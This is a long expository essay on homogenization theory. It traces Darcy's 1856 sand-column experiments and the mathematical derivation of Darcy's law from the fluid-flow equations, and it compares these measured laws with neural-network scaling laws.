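# Deriving macroscopic laws from microscopic mechanisms: homogenization, from Darcy's law to neural networks

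## Darcy's law and the question it raises about neural networks

Homogenization is a method in applied mathematics for deriving the law that governs a material on a coarse scale from the equations that hold on a fine one. The internal structure of sand or concrete is too small and irregular to track piece by piece, yet engineers describe these materials with short equations containing one or two coefficients. Homogenization obtains such an equation as the limit of the fine-scale equations when the fine structure becomes very small compared with the whole. The fine scale is called microscopic and the coarse scale macroscopic, whatever their actual sizes. In wet sand, the microscopic scale is that of the pores between the grains.

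The textbook example is Darcy's law for water seeping through sand. The French engineer Henry Darcy published it in 1856 as a summary of measurements, and mathematicians derived it from the equations of fluid flow more than a century later. Our knowledge of neural networks has a similar gap. Engineers specify every elementary operation in a network, but most of what they know about its overall behaviour comes from measurement.

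### The sand columns of Dijon

Darcy had built the water supply of Dijon around 1840, using a spring clean enough to need no filter. Other cities filtered their water through beds of sand. According to Bobeck (2013), who translated Darcy's book into English, Darcy meant his experiments to help these cities make their filters smaller.

Nobody had a reliable formula for the resistance of a sand bed. Engineers instead used the formula for water escaping through a hole in a tank, in which the flow grows with the square root of the driving height (Brown, 2002, *Henry Darcy and the making of a law*). Darcy had applied it in 1834 to a well in Dijon, where pumping 125, 272 and 575 litres a minute had lowered the water by 1.8, 3.8 and 5.8 metres. Brown points out that a straight line fits those figures well, though turbulence in the pump pipe makes the line hard to interpret. Darcy kept to the square-root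 formula, so it was still an alternative to a linear law when he turned to sand twenty years later.

Darcy's apparatus, at a hospital in Dijon, was a vertical steel pipe with an inner diameter of 0.35 metres and a screen near the bottom to hold up the sand. Darcy and his assistant Charles Ritter filled the pipe with water before adding sand from the river Saône, so that no air stayed in the pores. Water from the hospital's supply entered at the top, ran down through the sand and collected in a measuring box. Mercury gauges showed the pressure above and below the sand. For each trial, the experimenters set the inlet valve, waited for the flow to settle, read the gauges and timed the outflow for 10 to 25 minutes. The supply pressure jumped whenever someone elsewhere in the building turned a tap.

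They reported 35 trials in two sets, with sand between 0.58 and 1.71 metres high. Urumović (2005), in *Uz 150. obljetnicu Darcyjeva zakona*, dates the first set to between 29 October and 2 November 1855. It used four packings of sand, washed to different degrees, with the outlet open to the air. Flows ranged from 2.13 to 29.4 litres a minute and head losses from 1.11 to 13.93 metres. Head is pressure expressed as the height of a column of water, plus the elevation of the point of measurement; head loss is the drop in head across the sand. Ritter carried out the second set in February 1856 on a single packing, changing the pressure at both ends and sometimes applying suction at the outlet. The ratio of flow to head loss hardly changed, so the flow depended on the difference in head between the two ends, not on how high the pressure was.

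In modern notation, Darcy's result is

Q = C A (h₁ − h₂) / L

Here Q is the volume of water passing per second (m³/s), A is the cross-sectional area of the column (m²), L is the thickness of the sand (m), and h₁ and h₂ are the heads above and below it (m). C is the hydraulic conductivity (m/s), which hydrologists usually write as K, though K also stands for permeability, a different coefficient. As Penn State's *Darcy’s Experiments and Darcy’s Law* explains, every other term describes the driving force or the shape of the apparatus. If clay replaces the sand, C is the only factor that changes.

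Brown fitted straight lines to the published figures, and R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was above 0.98 for every set. But the conductivity Darcy printed for the fourth packing, 0.332 litres per second per square metre, doesn't match the recorded measurements, which give 0.209. The two agree if the bed was 2.70 metres high instead of the recorded 1.70, and the law itself can't be used to determine which height is right. A 2.70-metre bed would require a taller pipe than the one in Darcy's text, but not taller than the one in his drawing.

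### From a column to a point

Darcy's formula applies to a whole column of uniform sand. Later writers turned it into a statement about each point of a medium, which also covers uneven materials and fluids other than water. With gravity left out, it reads

q = −(K/μ) ∇p

The flux q is the volume of fluid crossing one square metre of the medium per second, so its unit is m/s. It is smaller than the speed of the fluid in the pores, because the square metre includes grains as well as gaps. The viscosity μ measures the fluid's internal friction in pascal-seconds; for water at room temperature it is about 0.001. The pressure gradient ∇p gives the direction in which pressure rises fastest and how fast it rises, in pascals per metre. The minus sign means that fluid flows from high pressure to low. The permeability K depends only on the medium and is measured in m². Where gravity matters, ∇p − ρg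 replaces ∇p, where ρ is the fluid's density and g is the downward acceleration due to gravity.

Comparing the two forms gives K = Cμ/(ρg), where g is now the size of that acceleration. For Darcy's fourth packing, K is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ m² with the lower conductivity and 3.4 × 10⁻¹¹ m² with the higher, or roughly 20 to 35 square micrometres. In a medium whose structure has a preferred direction, such as layered rock, K becomes a matrix, because a push in one direction can drive flow partly in another.

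The quantities in this equation are local but still macroscopic. Marle (2006), in *Henry Darcy et les écoulements de fluides en milieu poreux*, stresses that they are meaningful only for a small block of the medium, not inside a single pore. The velocity between grains changes in size and direction over a fraction of a millimetre, and the flux q averages over these changes.

Darcy's law was a phenomenological law, meaning a regular relation between macroscopic quantities that is found by measurement rather than derived from the parts. It includes no pores or grains, and represents all the properties of the sand with one coefficient. Darcy obtained this coefficient by fitting and described it only as "a coefficient dependent on the permeability of the layer". Marle lists laws from before 1856 that also make a flow proportional to the imbalance that drives it: Fourier's for heat, Ohm's for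 electric current, Poiseuille's for narrow tubes and Fick's for diffusion. Marle thinks it very likely that Darcy knew some of them and drew on them.

After one good measurement, an engineer can use the law to predict the flow through the same sand at other pressures and thicknesses. But the measurement gives no way to calculate K for a new sand from the shapes of its grains, and it doesn't show how far the proportionality extends. Darcy suspected a limit. Urumović quotes a footnote in which Darcy recalls that very narrow pipes behaved the same way as long as the water moved no faster than 10 or 11 centimetres a second. To find the limit for sand, he would have needed faster flows through the column.

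### The equations inside the pores

The microscopic description was partly available before Darcy began. Claude-Louis Navier published equations for viscous flow in 1823, and Brown notes that Navier was teaching at the engineering school that Darcy entered that same year. In their finished form, the Navier–Stokes equations for a fluid of constant density are

ρ (∂v/∂t + (v·∇)v) = −∇p + μ∇²v + ρg

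∇·v = 0

Here v is the velocity of the fluid at a point inside a pore. The first equation is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid. Per unit volume, the left side is the parcel's mass times its acceleration, and the right side is the sum of the forces on it: the push from higher to lower pressure, friction with neighbouring fluid moving at a different speed, and gravity. The second equation is conservation of volume, so as much fluid leaves any small region as enters it.

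These equations hold only in the gaps between the grains. At the surface of each grain, we add the no-slip condition, v = 0, because a viscous fluid sticks to a solid wall. The sand affects the flow only through the position of these surfaces.

Density and viscosity can be measured in experiments that don't involve sand, so someone who knew the position of every grain could in principle calculate the flow through Darcy's pipe without running water through it. The obstacle is the number of grains. If they were half a millimetre across and filled 60 per cent of the space, one metre of the column would hold nearly a billion of them. A derivation of Darcy's law has to reduce the effect of all their surfaces to a single coefficient.

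### Neural networks in the same terms

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, most of them called weights. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function:

y = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, and b is another adjustable number. The function σ is nonlinear, and often replaces negative values with zero. Neurons working in parallel form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

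Language models work on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of these models are transformers, networks that keep a list of numbers for each token and update it layer by layer. Some updates come from neurons that process each token separately, and the rest come from attention heads. For each token, a head computes how relevant the other tokens are and adds up information from them, weighted by relevance. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token.

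Training adjusts the weights. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network performs; for a language model it is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

θₜ stands for all the parameters after t steps, L for the loss and ∇L for the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Practical training estimates the gradient from a small batch of data at each step and uses more elaborate update rules, but those too are explicit formulas.

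So researchers know every microscopic equation for neural networks as well. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) give this as their main reason for optimism in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. The architecture, data, loss and update rule are all specified, and anyone training a network can record every weight and gradient. In their view the difficulty is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*". By contrast, the exact positions of the sand grains in Darcy's pipe are lost for good. Simon and colleagues concede, however, that nobody has found a simple description of the distribution the data come from, and a network's final weights depend on that distribution.

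### A measured law for networks

The best-known macroscopic regularities of networks are the neural scaling laws: measured power laws that relate a model's loss to its size, the amount of its training data or the computation spent on training. Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu reported such curves in 2017 for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured them for transformers over many orders of magnitude. When data and training time were not the bottleneck, the loss followed

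L(N) ≈ (N₀/N)^α

with N the number of parameters, N₀ a fitted constant and α about 0.076. A model ten times larger therefore had a loss about 16 per cent lower. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for a study of 2022 and fitted size and data together:

L(N, D) = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. All five constants (E, a, b, α and β) came from fitting. Based on their curves, Kaplan's group recommended using most of any extra computation for a larger model, while Hoffmann's recommended using it to increase model size and data in equal proportion. With only fitted curves, settling such a disagreement means training more models.

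Scaling laws are phenomenological in the same sense as Darcy's law. No weight, neuron or attention head appears in them, and their coefficients are fitted. Simon and colleagues list them in a table with the laws of Ohm, Boyle and Poiseuille. Darcy's law is not in that table, so the analogy with it extends their comparison.

The analogy is loose in one respect, because Darcy's law describes one sand under different pressures, while a scaling law compares the final losses of different networks, each trained from scratch. The nearest counterpart to a scaling law in a porous medium might be a rule for how permeability changes with grain size. The counterpart to Darcy's law would be an equation for how a single network's averages change from layer to layer or from one training step to the next.

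Darcy's law for flow through sand, including its coefficient, can be derived from the microscopic equations. It is an open question whether the laws measured in neural networks can be derived in the same way from neurons, attention heads and gradient steps, and whether such a derivation would explain them.

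## How Darcy's law is derived from the equations of fluid flow

The derivation compares two lengths. One is the size of a typical grain or pore, ℓ, and the other is the size of the whole system, L, such as the height of a sand column. Dividing the first by the second gives the scale ratio:

ε = ℓ/L

For half-millimetre grains in a metre of sand, ε is 0.0005. The derivation takes the limit as ε goes to zero and uses it to approximate the flow at the actual value of ε.

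In *Darcy's Law for Flow in Porous Media and the Two-Space Method*, Keller (1980) derived Darcy's law from the Navier–Stokes equations in this way. *Homogenisation of the Stokes equations for evolving microstructure* (2021) attributes other early derivations to Lions and Sanchez-Palencia. Mei (2002) goes through much the same steps for MIT students in *Lecture Notes on Fluid Dynamics*.

### Why plain averaging can fail

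Keller begins with an easier problem, heat conduction in a rod whose conductivity varies rapidly along its length. A wall made of many thin layers behaves the same way. Suppose the layers are equally thick, their conductivities alternate between 1 and 100 in any unit, and heat flows straight across them. The conductivity of the whole wall is then about 1.98, far below the average of 50.5 that one might expect.

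Write u for the temperature and k for the conductivity, so that the heat flux is −k du/dx. In a steady state the same amount of heat crosses every layer, so the temperature gradient has to be 100 times steeper in the layers that conduct badly. These layers account for 99 per cent of the temperature drop. Adding up the drops gives the conductivity of the wall:

k* = 1/⟨1/k⟩ = 2/(1/1 + 1/100) ≈ 1.98

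The angle brackets stand for an average over the layers, and k* is the harmonic mean of the layers' conductivities. Doubling the higher conductivity from 100 to 200 would raise k* only to 1.99.

Plain averaging replaces the average of a product (conductivity times gradient) with the product of the two averages. This gives the wrong result when heat flows across the layers, because the gradient is steep exactly where the conductivity is low. When heat flows along the layers, the gradient is the same in all of them, so the arithmetic mean of 50.5 is correct. The number k* is an effective coefficient, which represents the microstructure in the macroscopic law. It depends on the arrangement of the materials as well as their proportions. *Homogenization via formal multiscale asymptotics and volume averaging* (Davit, Bell and colleagues, 2013) describes the harmonic and arithmetic means as the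 fundamental bounds on such a coefficient. Other arrangements give values between them.

Keller derives the harmonic mean twice, first from the exact temperature and then by a method that doesn't need the exact temperature. The second method introduces another coordinate, y = x/ε, which changes noticeably from one layer to the next. It writes the temperature as a series, u₀ + εu₁ + …, and the leading term u₀ turns out not to depend on y. The next equation in the series is

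∂/∂y [k(y) (∂u₁/∂y + ∂u₀/∂x)] = 0

The expression in square brackets is the negative of the heat flux, so the equation means that the flux is the same in neighbouring layers. For the correction u₁ to stay bounded over many layers, the bracket must equal k* ∂u₀/∂x, where k* is the harmonic mean. The same procedure gives Darcy's law, with velocity and pressure in place of temperature.

### Which forces matter inside a pore

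In steady flow, the Navier–Stokes equation reduces to

ρ (v·∇)v = −∇p + μ∇²v

The equation has no gravity term if p is the pressure minus the pressure the fluid would have at rest. The left side represents inertia, and the last term represents friction.

Mei estimates the size of each term before solving anything. If the pressure falls by an amount P over the length L, its gradient is about P/L. The velocity rises from zero at the surface of a grain to some typical value U in the middle of the pore. It does so over a distance of about ℓ, which makes the friction term about μU/ℓ². In slow flow these two forces balance, so

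U = ℓ²P/(μL)

This estimate already looks like Darcy's law, with the velocity proportional to the pressure gradient, inversely proportional to the viscosity, and multiplied by an area. But it is a very poor prediction. For half-millimetre grains, the area ℓ² is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ m², roughly ten thousand times the permeability of Darcy's fourth packing. The missing factor depends on the shape of the pores, and the remaining steps show how to calculate it.

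Inertia still has to be compared with friction. Their ratio inside a pore is the Reynolds number,

Re = ρUℓ/μ

If we now measure lengths in units of L, velocities in units of U and pressures in units of P, and write u for the rescaled velocity, the equations become

ε Re (u·∇)u = −∇p + ε²∇²u

∇·u = 0

Mei assumes that Re is no larger than about ε, which makes the equations at every later step linear. A small Re is enough for Darcy's law, because inertia then affects only the corrections to the leading-order equations. Darcy's slowest trial had a Reynolds number of about 0.2 if the grains were half a millimetre across, so it was far from meeting Mei's condition. Keller keeps the inertia term for longer and derives a nonlinear relation between flow and pressure gradient, which reduces to Darcy's law when the driving force is small.

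Friction matters despite the factor ε², because the velocity changes so quickly from one side of a pore to the other that its second derivatives are of order 1/ε², which cancels the small factor. Setting ε to zero at this point would remove friction and leave only ∇p = 0, which does not relate the velocity to the pressure gradient. The method therefore has to keep track of the rapid changes in velocity.

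### Two coordinates for one position

The solution is to describe each point by two coordinates. The slow coordinate x is its position in units of L, and gives its place in the column. The fast coordinate y = x/ε is the same position in units of ℓ, and gives its place among the neighbouring grains. A step from one grain to the next changes y by about 1 and x by only 0.0005. When a quantity depends on both coordinates, its gradient has two parts:

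∇ = ∇_x + (1/ε)∇_y

The method treats x and y as independent, although one is a multiple of the other. Davit and colleagues call this a delicate point and justify it only in the limit ε → 0. Physically, this independence means that fluid in a pore responds to the surrounding grains and to the local pressure gradient, which is nearly uniform across the pore.

Mei's version also assumes that the medium is periodic, with one cell of grains and pores, of width ℓ, repeating in every direction. The shape of the cell may change slowly over the length of the column. Velocity and pressure should then repeat from cell to cell too, apart from slow changes, and we can write them as series in ε:

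u = u₀(x, y) + ε u₁(x, y) + ε² u₂(x, y) + …

p = p₀(x, y) + ε p₁(x, y) + ε² p₂(x, y) + …

Substituting this two-scale expansion into the flow equations gives terms multiplied by 1/ε, 1, ε and so on. Since the equations must hold as ε shrinks, the terms with each power of ε must balance separately.

The terms in 1/ε give

∇_y p₀ = 0

∇_y·u₀ = 0

The first of these equations implies that the leading pressure p₀ doesn't vary within a cell, so it depends on x alone. If the head drops by one metre across a metre of sand, the pressure falls by about 10,000 pascals over that metre, but by only about 5 pascals over half a millimetre. The pressure therefore has a definite value at each macroscopic point, even though each such point contains many pores. The second equation is conservation of volume inside the cell.

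The next terms in the force equation give

∇_y²u₀ − ∇_y p₁ = ∇_x p₀

with u₀ = 0 on the surfaces of the grains. Inertia would appear here if Re were of order 1. Without it, the flow in the cell obeys the Stokes equations, the form that the Navier–Stokes equations take for very slow flow. The right side doesn't depend on y, so within one cell the macroscopic pressure gradient acts as a uniform force on the fluid. The small pressure p₁ adjusts so that the fluid goes around the grains.

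### The cell problem

The Stokes equations are linear. If the force doubles, the velocity doubles everywhere in the cell, and the flow driven by two forces together is the sum of the flows they would drive separately. It is therefore enough to solve the equations for a force of size one along each of the three axes. For axis j, call the resulting velocity wⱼ and the accompanying pressure aⱼ, and let eⱼ be an arrow of length one along the axis. The equations are

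∇_y²wⱼ − ∇_y aⱼ = −eⱼ

∇_y·wⱼ = 0

with wⱼ = 0 on the grain surfaces, and with wⱼ and aⱼ repeating from one cell to the next. This is the cell problem. The actual flow for any pressure gradient follows from its three solutions:

u₀ = −(w₁ ∂p₀/∂x₁ + w₂ ∂p₀/∂x₂ + w₃ ∂p₀/∂x₃)

The three velocities, put side by side, form a matrix that multiplies the slow pressure gradient. The equations for these velocities depend only on the shape of the pores, because the rescaling has removed the viscosity, the height of the column and the pressure at its ends.

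The final step is to average u₀ over the cell. The average includes the space occupied by grains, where the velocity counts as zero, because the flux q in Darcy's law refers to a square metre of the whole medium. Let kᵢⱼ be the average over the cell of the i-th component of wⱼ. In ordinary units, the result is

q = −(K/μ) ∇p, with K = ℓ²k

This is Darcy's law, and the permeability K is now a quantity that one can compute from the geometry. (Mei includes the viscosity in the coefficient and so calls it the hydraulic conductivity.)

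The derivation also gives the macroscopic form of mass conservation. The second set of terms from ∇·u = 0 is

∇_x·u₀ + ∇_y·u₁ = 0

When we average this over a cell, the second term becomes the net outflow of u₁ through the boundary of the fluid. Nothing passes through the grain surfaces, because of the no-slip condition, and the flows through opposite faces of the cell cancel, because of periodicity. What remains is ∇·q = 0, and together with Darcy's law this gives

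∇·(K∇p) = 0

There is now one equation for one unknown, the macroscopic pressure. In a uniform column with impermeable sides, the solution changes linearly from top to bottom, which gives Darcy's original formula for the flow.

Hilfer, in *Single Phase Fluid Flow*, derives the same law directly from the Stokes equations and notes that K is symmetric and positive definite. Both properties follow from the cell problem. Multiplying the equation for wᵢ by wⱼ and integrating over the fluid shows that kᵢⱼ is the cell average of the product of the two velocity gradients, summed over their components. Swapping i and j doesn't change this product, so K is symmetric, and there are always three perpendicular directions in which the fluid moves exactly along the push. For a push in any direction, the corresponding average is a sum of squares that measures the energy lost to friction, so the net flow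 can't go against the push.

### Why the derivation needs no extra closure assumption

Averaging the Stokes equations directly over one cell would have been quicker, but it shows only that the macroscopic pressure gradient balances the drag of the grains on the fluid. The drag depends on the flow near every grain surface, and the averaged equation provides no way to calculate it from p and q. We could assume that the drag is proportional to q, but that would be assuming Darcy's law.

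Closure means that the macroscopic quantities alone determine how they behave. When averaging leaves an unknown microscopic term, a rule added to determine it is called a closure assumption. Here the cell problem replaces such a rule, because it determines the detailed flow for a given macroscopic gradient, and that flow determines the drag. Mei concludes that the method needs no additional closure assumptions, though it still relies on the earlier assumptions of a small scale ratio, slow flow and a repeating cell. For periodic media, Luc Tartar proved rigorously in 1980 that the exact solutions approach this limit.

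A second approach, volume averaging, starts by averaging the equations over a ball or block that moves through the medium. It splits each quantity into its average and a deviation, and only then makes assumptions about the sizes of the terms, to simplify the equation for the deviation. A periodic cell is usually introduced only at the end, to compute the coefficient. Davit and colleagues applied both methods to the same diffusion problem and obtained the same cell problems and effective coefficients. This agreement makes it less likely that the result is an artefact of the series in ε, though both methods require the microscopic length to be small compared with the macroscopic one.

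### Permeability from geometry

For straight parallel tubes, the cell problem has a solution that one can write down. A force of size one along a tube of radius R produces the velocity (R² − r²)/4 at a distance r from the centre, in units where the viscosity is 1. Adding this up over the cross-section of the tube gives πR⁴/8. If the tubes occupy a fraction n of the medium's cross-section (the porosity), the average over the whole medium is

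K = nR²/8

With n = 0.4 and R = 0.1 mm, the permeability is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ m². This value applies only to flow along the tubes, and a force at right angles to them produces no flow.

The formula also shows that porosity alone doesn't determine permeability. Replacing each tube with four tubes of half the radius leaves n the same but reduces K to a quarter of its value, because more of the fluid is then close to a wall.

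Sand has no straight tubes, but for a long time engineers have treated it as a bundle of winding ones. Josef Kozeny proposed the idea in 1927 and Philip Carman developed it in the 1930s. In Hilfer's notation, slightly adapted, the permeability of such a bundle is approximately

K = n³/(2τ²S²)

S is the area of the pore walls per unit volume of the medium, and τ is the length of the winding tubes divided by the straight distance. For a bed of equal spheres of diameter d, S is 6(1 − n)/d. Measurements on packed beds fit a τ² of about 2.5, and with this value the formula becomes the Kozeny–Carman equation:

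K = n³d²/(180(1 − n)²)

So it is partly derived and partly fitted. For 0.5 mm grains and a porosity of 0.4, it gives a permeability of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ m², half the value for the tubes.

Darcy's fourth packing had a permeability of 2 to 3.4 × 10⁻¹¹ m², around a tenth of that. At the same porosity, the Kozeny–Carman equation gives this permeability for grains of 0.14 to 0.19 mm. A lower porosity would also help explain the low permeability, since small grains in river sand can fill the gaps between larger ones. We can't tell from the measured permeability which explanation is right.

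Solving the cell problem on a computer avoids the imaginary tubes. Bang and Lukkassen (1999), in *Application of homogenization theory related to Stokes flow in porous media*, did this for regular arrays of obstacles with a commercial fluid-dynamics program. For a cube containing a sphere whose radius was a quarter of the cube's width, they obtained k = 0.058 with 10 grid points along each side and 0.071 with 50, so the value was settling at about 0.07. If the cube is one millimetre wide, this corresponds to a permeability of about 7 × 10⁻⁸ m². For long parallel cylinders of the same relative radius, with the flow across them, k fell from 0.025 on the coarsest grid to 0.020 on the finest.

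The spheres in that example fill only 6.5 per cent of the space. The Kozeny–Carman equation would give a k of about 0.26, nearly four times the correct value, because its constant comes from packed beds and isn't reliable at porosities much higher than theirs. The two approaches are closer for denser arrangements. Mei reports that finite-element solutions of the cell problem, published with two colleagues in 1996, agree "fairly well" with the Kozeny–Carman equation, which summarizes data on irregular grains.

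Bang and Lukkassen also used the calculation in reverse, to design a filter of parallel fibres, each 0.6 mm thick, that would let water through at a chosen rate for a given pressure gradient. Their computed curve gave k for every relative thickness of the fibres, so they could read off the spacing they needed, about 2 mm.

### Media with a preferred direction

Rock has a counterpart to the layered wall. Even after we derive Darcy's law for a hand-sized sample, the permeability K may vary over metres. The equation ∇·(K∇p) = 0 then has the same form as the equation for heat in a material of varying conductivity, so we can homogenize it a second time. Hilfer does this and finds that Darcy's law holds again at the larger scale, with a new permeability.

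The effective permeability can depend on direction even when the original permeability doesn't. For example, a sandstone might have thin beds of equal thickness, with permeabilities of 1 and 100 in some unit, each the same in all directions. Its effective permeability is then 1.98 across the beds and 50.5 along them. A pressure gradient at 45 degrees to the beds drives an average flow at only about 2 degrees to them.

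Permeability usually varies less with direction in real samples. For Berea sandstone, a standard laboratory rock, *An interior penalty discontinuous Galerkin approach for 3D incompressible Navier--Stokes equation* (2018) computed the flow through an X-ray image and obtained permeabilities of 939, 1,016 and 743 millidarcies along the three axes. The highest value is 37 per cent above the lowest. A millidarcy is about 10⁻¹⁵ m², so this rock is about 20 to 45 times less permeable than Darcy's sand.

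### Media without a repeating cell

An obvious objection to the derivation is that no natural sand is periodic. *Asymptotic Expansion for Multiscale Problems on Non-periodic Stochastic Geometries* (2011) accepts this criticism but argues that many of the derived equations should still hold, because experiments confirm Darcy's law in most porous media. Those experiments support the law but not the derivation, so a derivation that applies to natural sand cannot assume a repeating cell.

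Keller's version partly extends to media that aren't periodic. For these, it requires only that the velocity and the small pressure correction stay bounded as y grows, and it averages over a larger and larger region instead of a single cell. It assumes that the solution is unique and that the average converges to a limit. In the layered wall, for example, the thicknesses could be random, provided that the average of 1/k over a long stretch is the same wherever the stretch begins.

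For random media, mathematicians usually obtain such a limit by assuming that the medium is stationary and ergodic. Stationary means that its statistics are the same everywhere, and ergodic means that one large enough sample contains the full range of local arrangements in their proper proportions. Bang and Lukkassen credit Beliaev and Kozlov (1996) with the first rigorous treatment of Stokes flow in porous media without the traditional assumption of periodicity.

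In practice, a block of the medium takes the place of the periodic cell. This block is the representative elementary volume. Its width has to be much larger than the pores and much smaller than the whole system, a condition that *On the range of validity of parabolic models for fluid flow* (2025) writes as

ℓ ≪ ℓ_REV ≪ L

where ℓ_REV is the width of the block. The classic definition, which *On non-uniqueness issues related to the permeability of a porous medium* (2021) takes from a 1972 textbook by Jacob Bear, is that adding or removing a few pores should make no significant difference to the block's porosity.

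How large the block must be depends on how much error is acceptable. According to *Pore-scale simulations of drainage in granular materials* (2016), the variance between blocks much larger than the irregularities falls in proportion to 1/volume, so reducing the typical deviation by a factor of ten takes a hundred times the volume. Averaging over many smaller blocks also reduces the scatter, but if small blocks give results that are wrong on average, that error remains.

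A volume that is representative for porosity may also be too small for permeability, which depends on how the pores connect. *On non-uniqueness issues related to the permeability of a porous medium* describes a test with random two-dimensional structures, 500 for each of three grid sizes from 20 × 20 to 60 × 60, all with a porosity of 0.6. The permeabilities varied widely, and the paper concludes that larger grids would not reduce the variance. This seems to contradict the 1/volume rule. A probable explanation is that the porosity was just above the threshold for flow. A square grid with randomly open cells has a continuous path across it only when slightly more than 59 per cent of the cells are open. Just above that threshold, the flow follows a few winding paths that can be as long as the sample itself. If this explains the result, ℓ is no longer the size of one pore, and none of the grids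 in the test was large enough to be representative.

### Computed and measured permeability

X-ray scanners can now record the pore space of a rock in three dimensions, so researchers can solve the cell problem for real geometries and compare the result with a laboratory measurement. Guibert, Nazarova and colleagues (2015), in *Computational Permeability Determination from Pore-Scale Imaging*, describe the procedure for a sandstone with a measured permeability of 320 millidarcies. Their image had a resolution of 9.6 micrometres. They calculated the porosity of larger and larger blocks, found that it levelled off at about one cubic millimetre, and worked with a block of 3.6 cubic millimetres. To obtain a periodic cell, they joined the block to its mirror images in all three directions, which made the computation eight times as large.

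They also simulated the laboratory set-up, with fixed pressures at two ends and solid walls on the other sides. Refining the computational mesh changed the permeability by what they call a non-negligible amount and tended to bring the results from the two set-ups closer together. Part of the uncertainty in a computed permeability therefore comes from the numerical method, even when everyone uses the same image.

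Andrä, Combaret and colleagues (2013), in *Digital rock physics benchmarks. Pt.II*, measured this uncertainty by running different programs on the same eight images of two sandstones, a carbonate rock and a pack of spheres. The highest computed permeability could be 1.5 times the lowest, but all the values were still within ranges consistent with the laboratory data.

Neumann, Barsi-Andreeta and colleagues (2020), in *High accuracy capillary network representation in digital rock reveals permeability scaling functions*, compared predicted and measured permeabilities for 11 sandstones. They replaced the pore space in each image with a network of very short tubes, applied the formula for flow in a tube to each one and required that fluid be conserved at every junction. This approximates the Stokes equations in the real pores. Each image covered a cube 2.25 mm wide, and the laboratory sample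 had more than 3,000 times the volume of that cube. Without calibration, the predictions differed from the measurements by 38 per cent on average. Predictions from a cruder network of spherical pores and cylindrical throats, built from the same images, differed by 92 per cent.

An average error of 38 per cent is large for an engineer, but it is small compared with the range of the measured permeabilities, from 9 to 386 millidarcies. Porosity would have predicted them poorly, since the Bandera Brown and Buff Berea sandstones both had a porosity of about 24 per cent but had permeabilities of 63 and 275 millidarcies. The comparison tests scanning, image processing, sampling and flow calculation together, so it can't show how much of the error, if any, is due to homogenization.

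Computed and measured permeability are less likely to agree when a rock has structure at intermediate scales. Haruzi, Katsman and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmark study using a multi-scale, multi-methodological approach for the petrophysical characterization*, studied three neighbouring sandstone layers in northern Israel. In the two layers of nearly pure quartz sandstone, the permeability computed from the pores agreed well with the laboratory estimates. The layer between them contained more clay, and its measured permeability varied strongly between samples. Even the upper quartz layer varied at two scales, with pores at about 0.1 mm and bands of iron oxide cement at about 3.5 mm. The bands controlled the permeability measured in the laboratory, so a block large enough to represent the pores but smaller than a band would give the permeability of only one part of the rock. *Scalable CFD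 Simulations in Multi-Billion Voxel Micro-CT Images of Porous Materials* (2025) uses a far larger image for a similar reason. The image covers a piece of Bentheimer sandstone about 12 mm wide and 65 mm long in about 41 billion volume elements, although a much smaller piece would be enough to measure the rock's porosity.

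## When the same equations give a different law

The two-scale expansion leads to Darcy's law by assuming that the velocity and pressure can be written as series in ε. Allaire (1993), in *Two-Scale Convergence and Homogenization of Periodic Structures*, stresses that this is not guaranteed, so the expansion can only suggest the macroscopic equation. A proof starts from the exact solutions, one for each ε, and shows that they approach the solution of that equation as ε goes to zero.

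Proofs also show which assumptions Darcy's law depends on and where it fails. If the obstacles are tiny compared with the gaps between them, or the fluid moves fast, the same microscopic equations lead to a different macroscopic law.

### Proving that the flow converges

For each ε, Allaire takes a region filled with grains spaced ε apart and considers the exact Stokes flow in the gaps. With a fixed viscosity, the velocity would shrink like ε² as the pores narrow, so Allaire sets the viscosity equal to ε² to keep the velocity from vanishing.

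The fluid occupies a different region for each ε, so we have to extend the solutions to the whole region before we can compare them. The velocity is easy to extend by setting it to zero inside the grains. Allaire extends the pressure by giving each grain the average pressure of the fluid in its cell. Finding a bound on the pressure that holds for every ε is harder. The standard bound includes a constant that depends on the fluid region and could grow without limit as the grains multiply. Tartar avoided this problem with an operator that turns any velocity field on the whole region into one that vanishes on the grains, without adding sources if the field had none.

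These bounds guarantee that the solutions have a limit, at least along some sequence of values of ε, but perhaps only a weak one. A sequence u_ε converges weakly to u if

∫ u_ε(x) φ(x) dx → ∫ u(x) φ(x) dx

for every fixed φ whose square has a finite integral. It converges strongly if ∫ |u_ε − u|² dx goes to zero. Weak convergence is convergence of averages. For example, sin(2πx/ε) converges weakly to zero, because its positive and negative parts cancel over any fixed stretch, although the wave never gets any lower. Its square converges weakly to ½. The limit of a product can therefore differ from the product of the limits, which is also why plain averaging failed for the layered wall.

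Tartar avoided this problem through his choice of test functions. To find the equation for the limit, we multiply the Stokes equations by a test function, integrate, and let ε go to zero. The test function must vanish on the grains, which an ordinary smooth function doesn't. Lu (2019) explains in *Homogenization of Stokes equations in perforated domains* that Tartar multiplied the smooth function by the solution of the cell problem, shrunk to size ε. The product vanishes on every grain and oscillates with the flow, so the integrals converge and give Darcy's law.

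Nguetseng and Allaire later developed a method that finds the limit equation and proves convergence in a single step. They say that u_ε two-scale converges to u₀(x, y) if

∫ u_ε(x) ψ(x, x/ε) dx → ∫∫ u₀(x, y) ψ(x, y) dx dy

for every smooth ψ that is periodic in y. Here y ranges over one cell of volume 1. Because the test function now oscillates too, the limit keeps the pattern inside the cell. The two-scale limit of sin(2πx/ε) is sin(2πy) instead of zero. A wave with a different period, such as sin(2πx/ε²), still averages out to zero.

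Allaire proves that every bounded sequence has a subsequence with a two-scale limit, and that averaging u₀ over the cell gives the weak limit u. Their sizes satisfy

lim ‖u_ε‖ ≥ ‖u₀‖ ≥ ‖u‖

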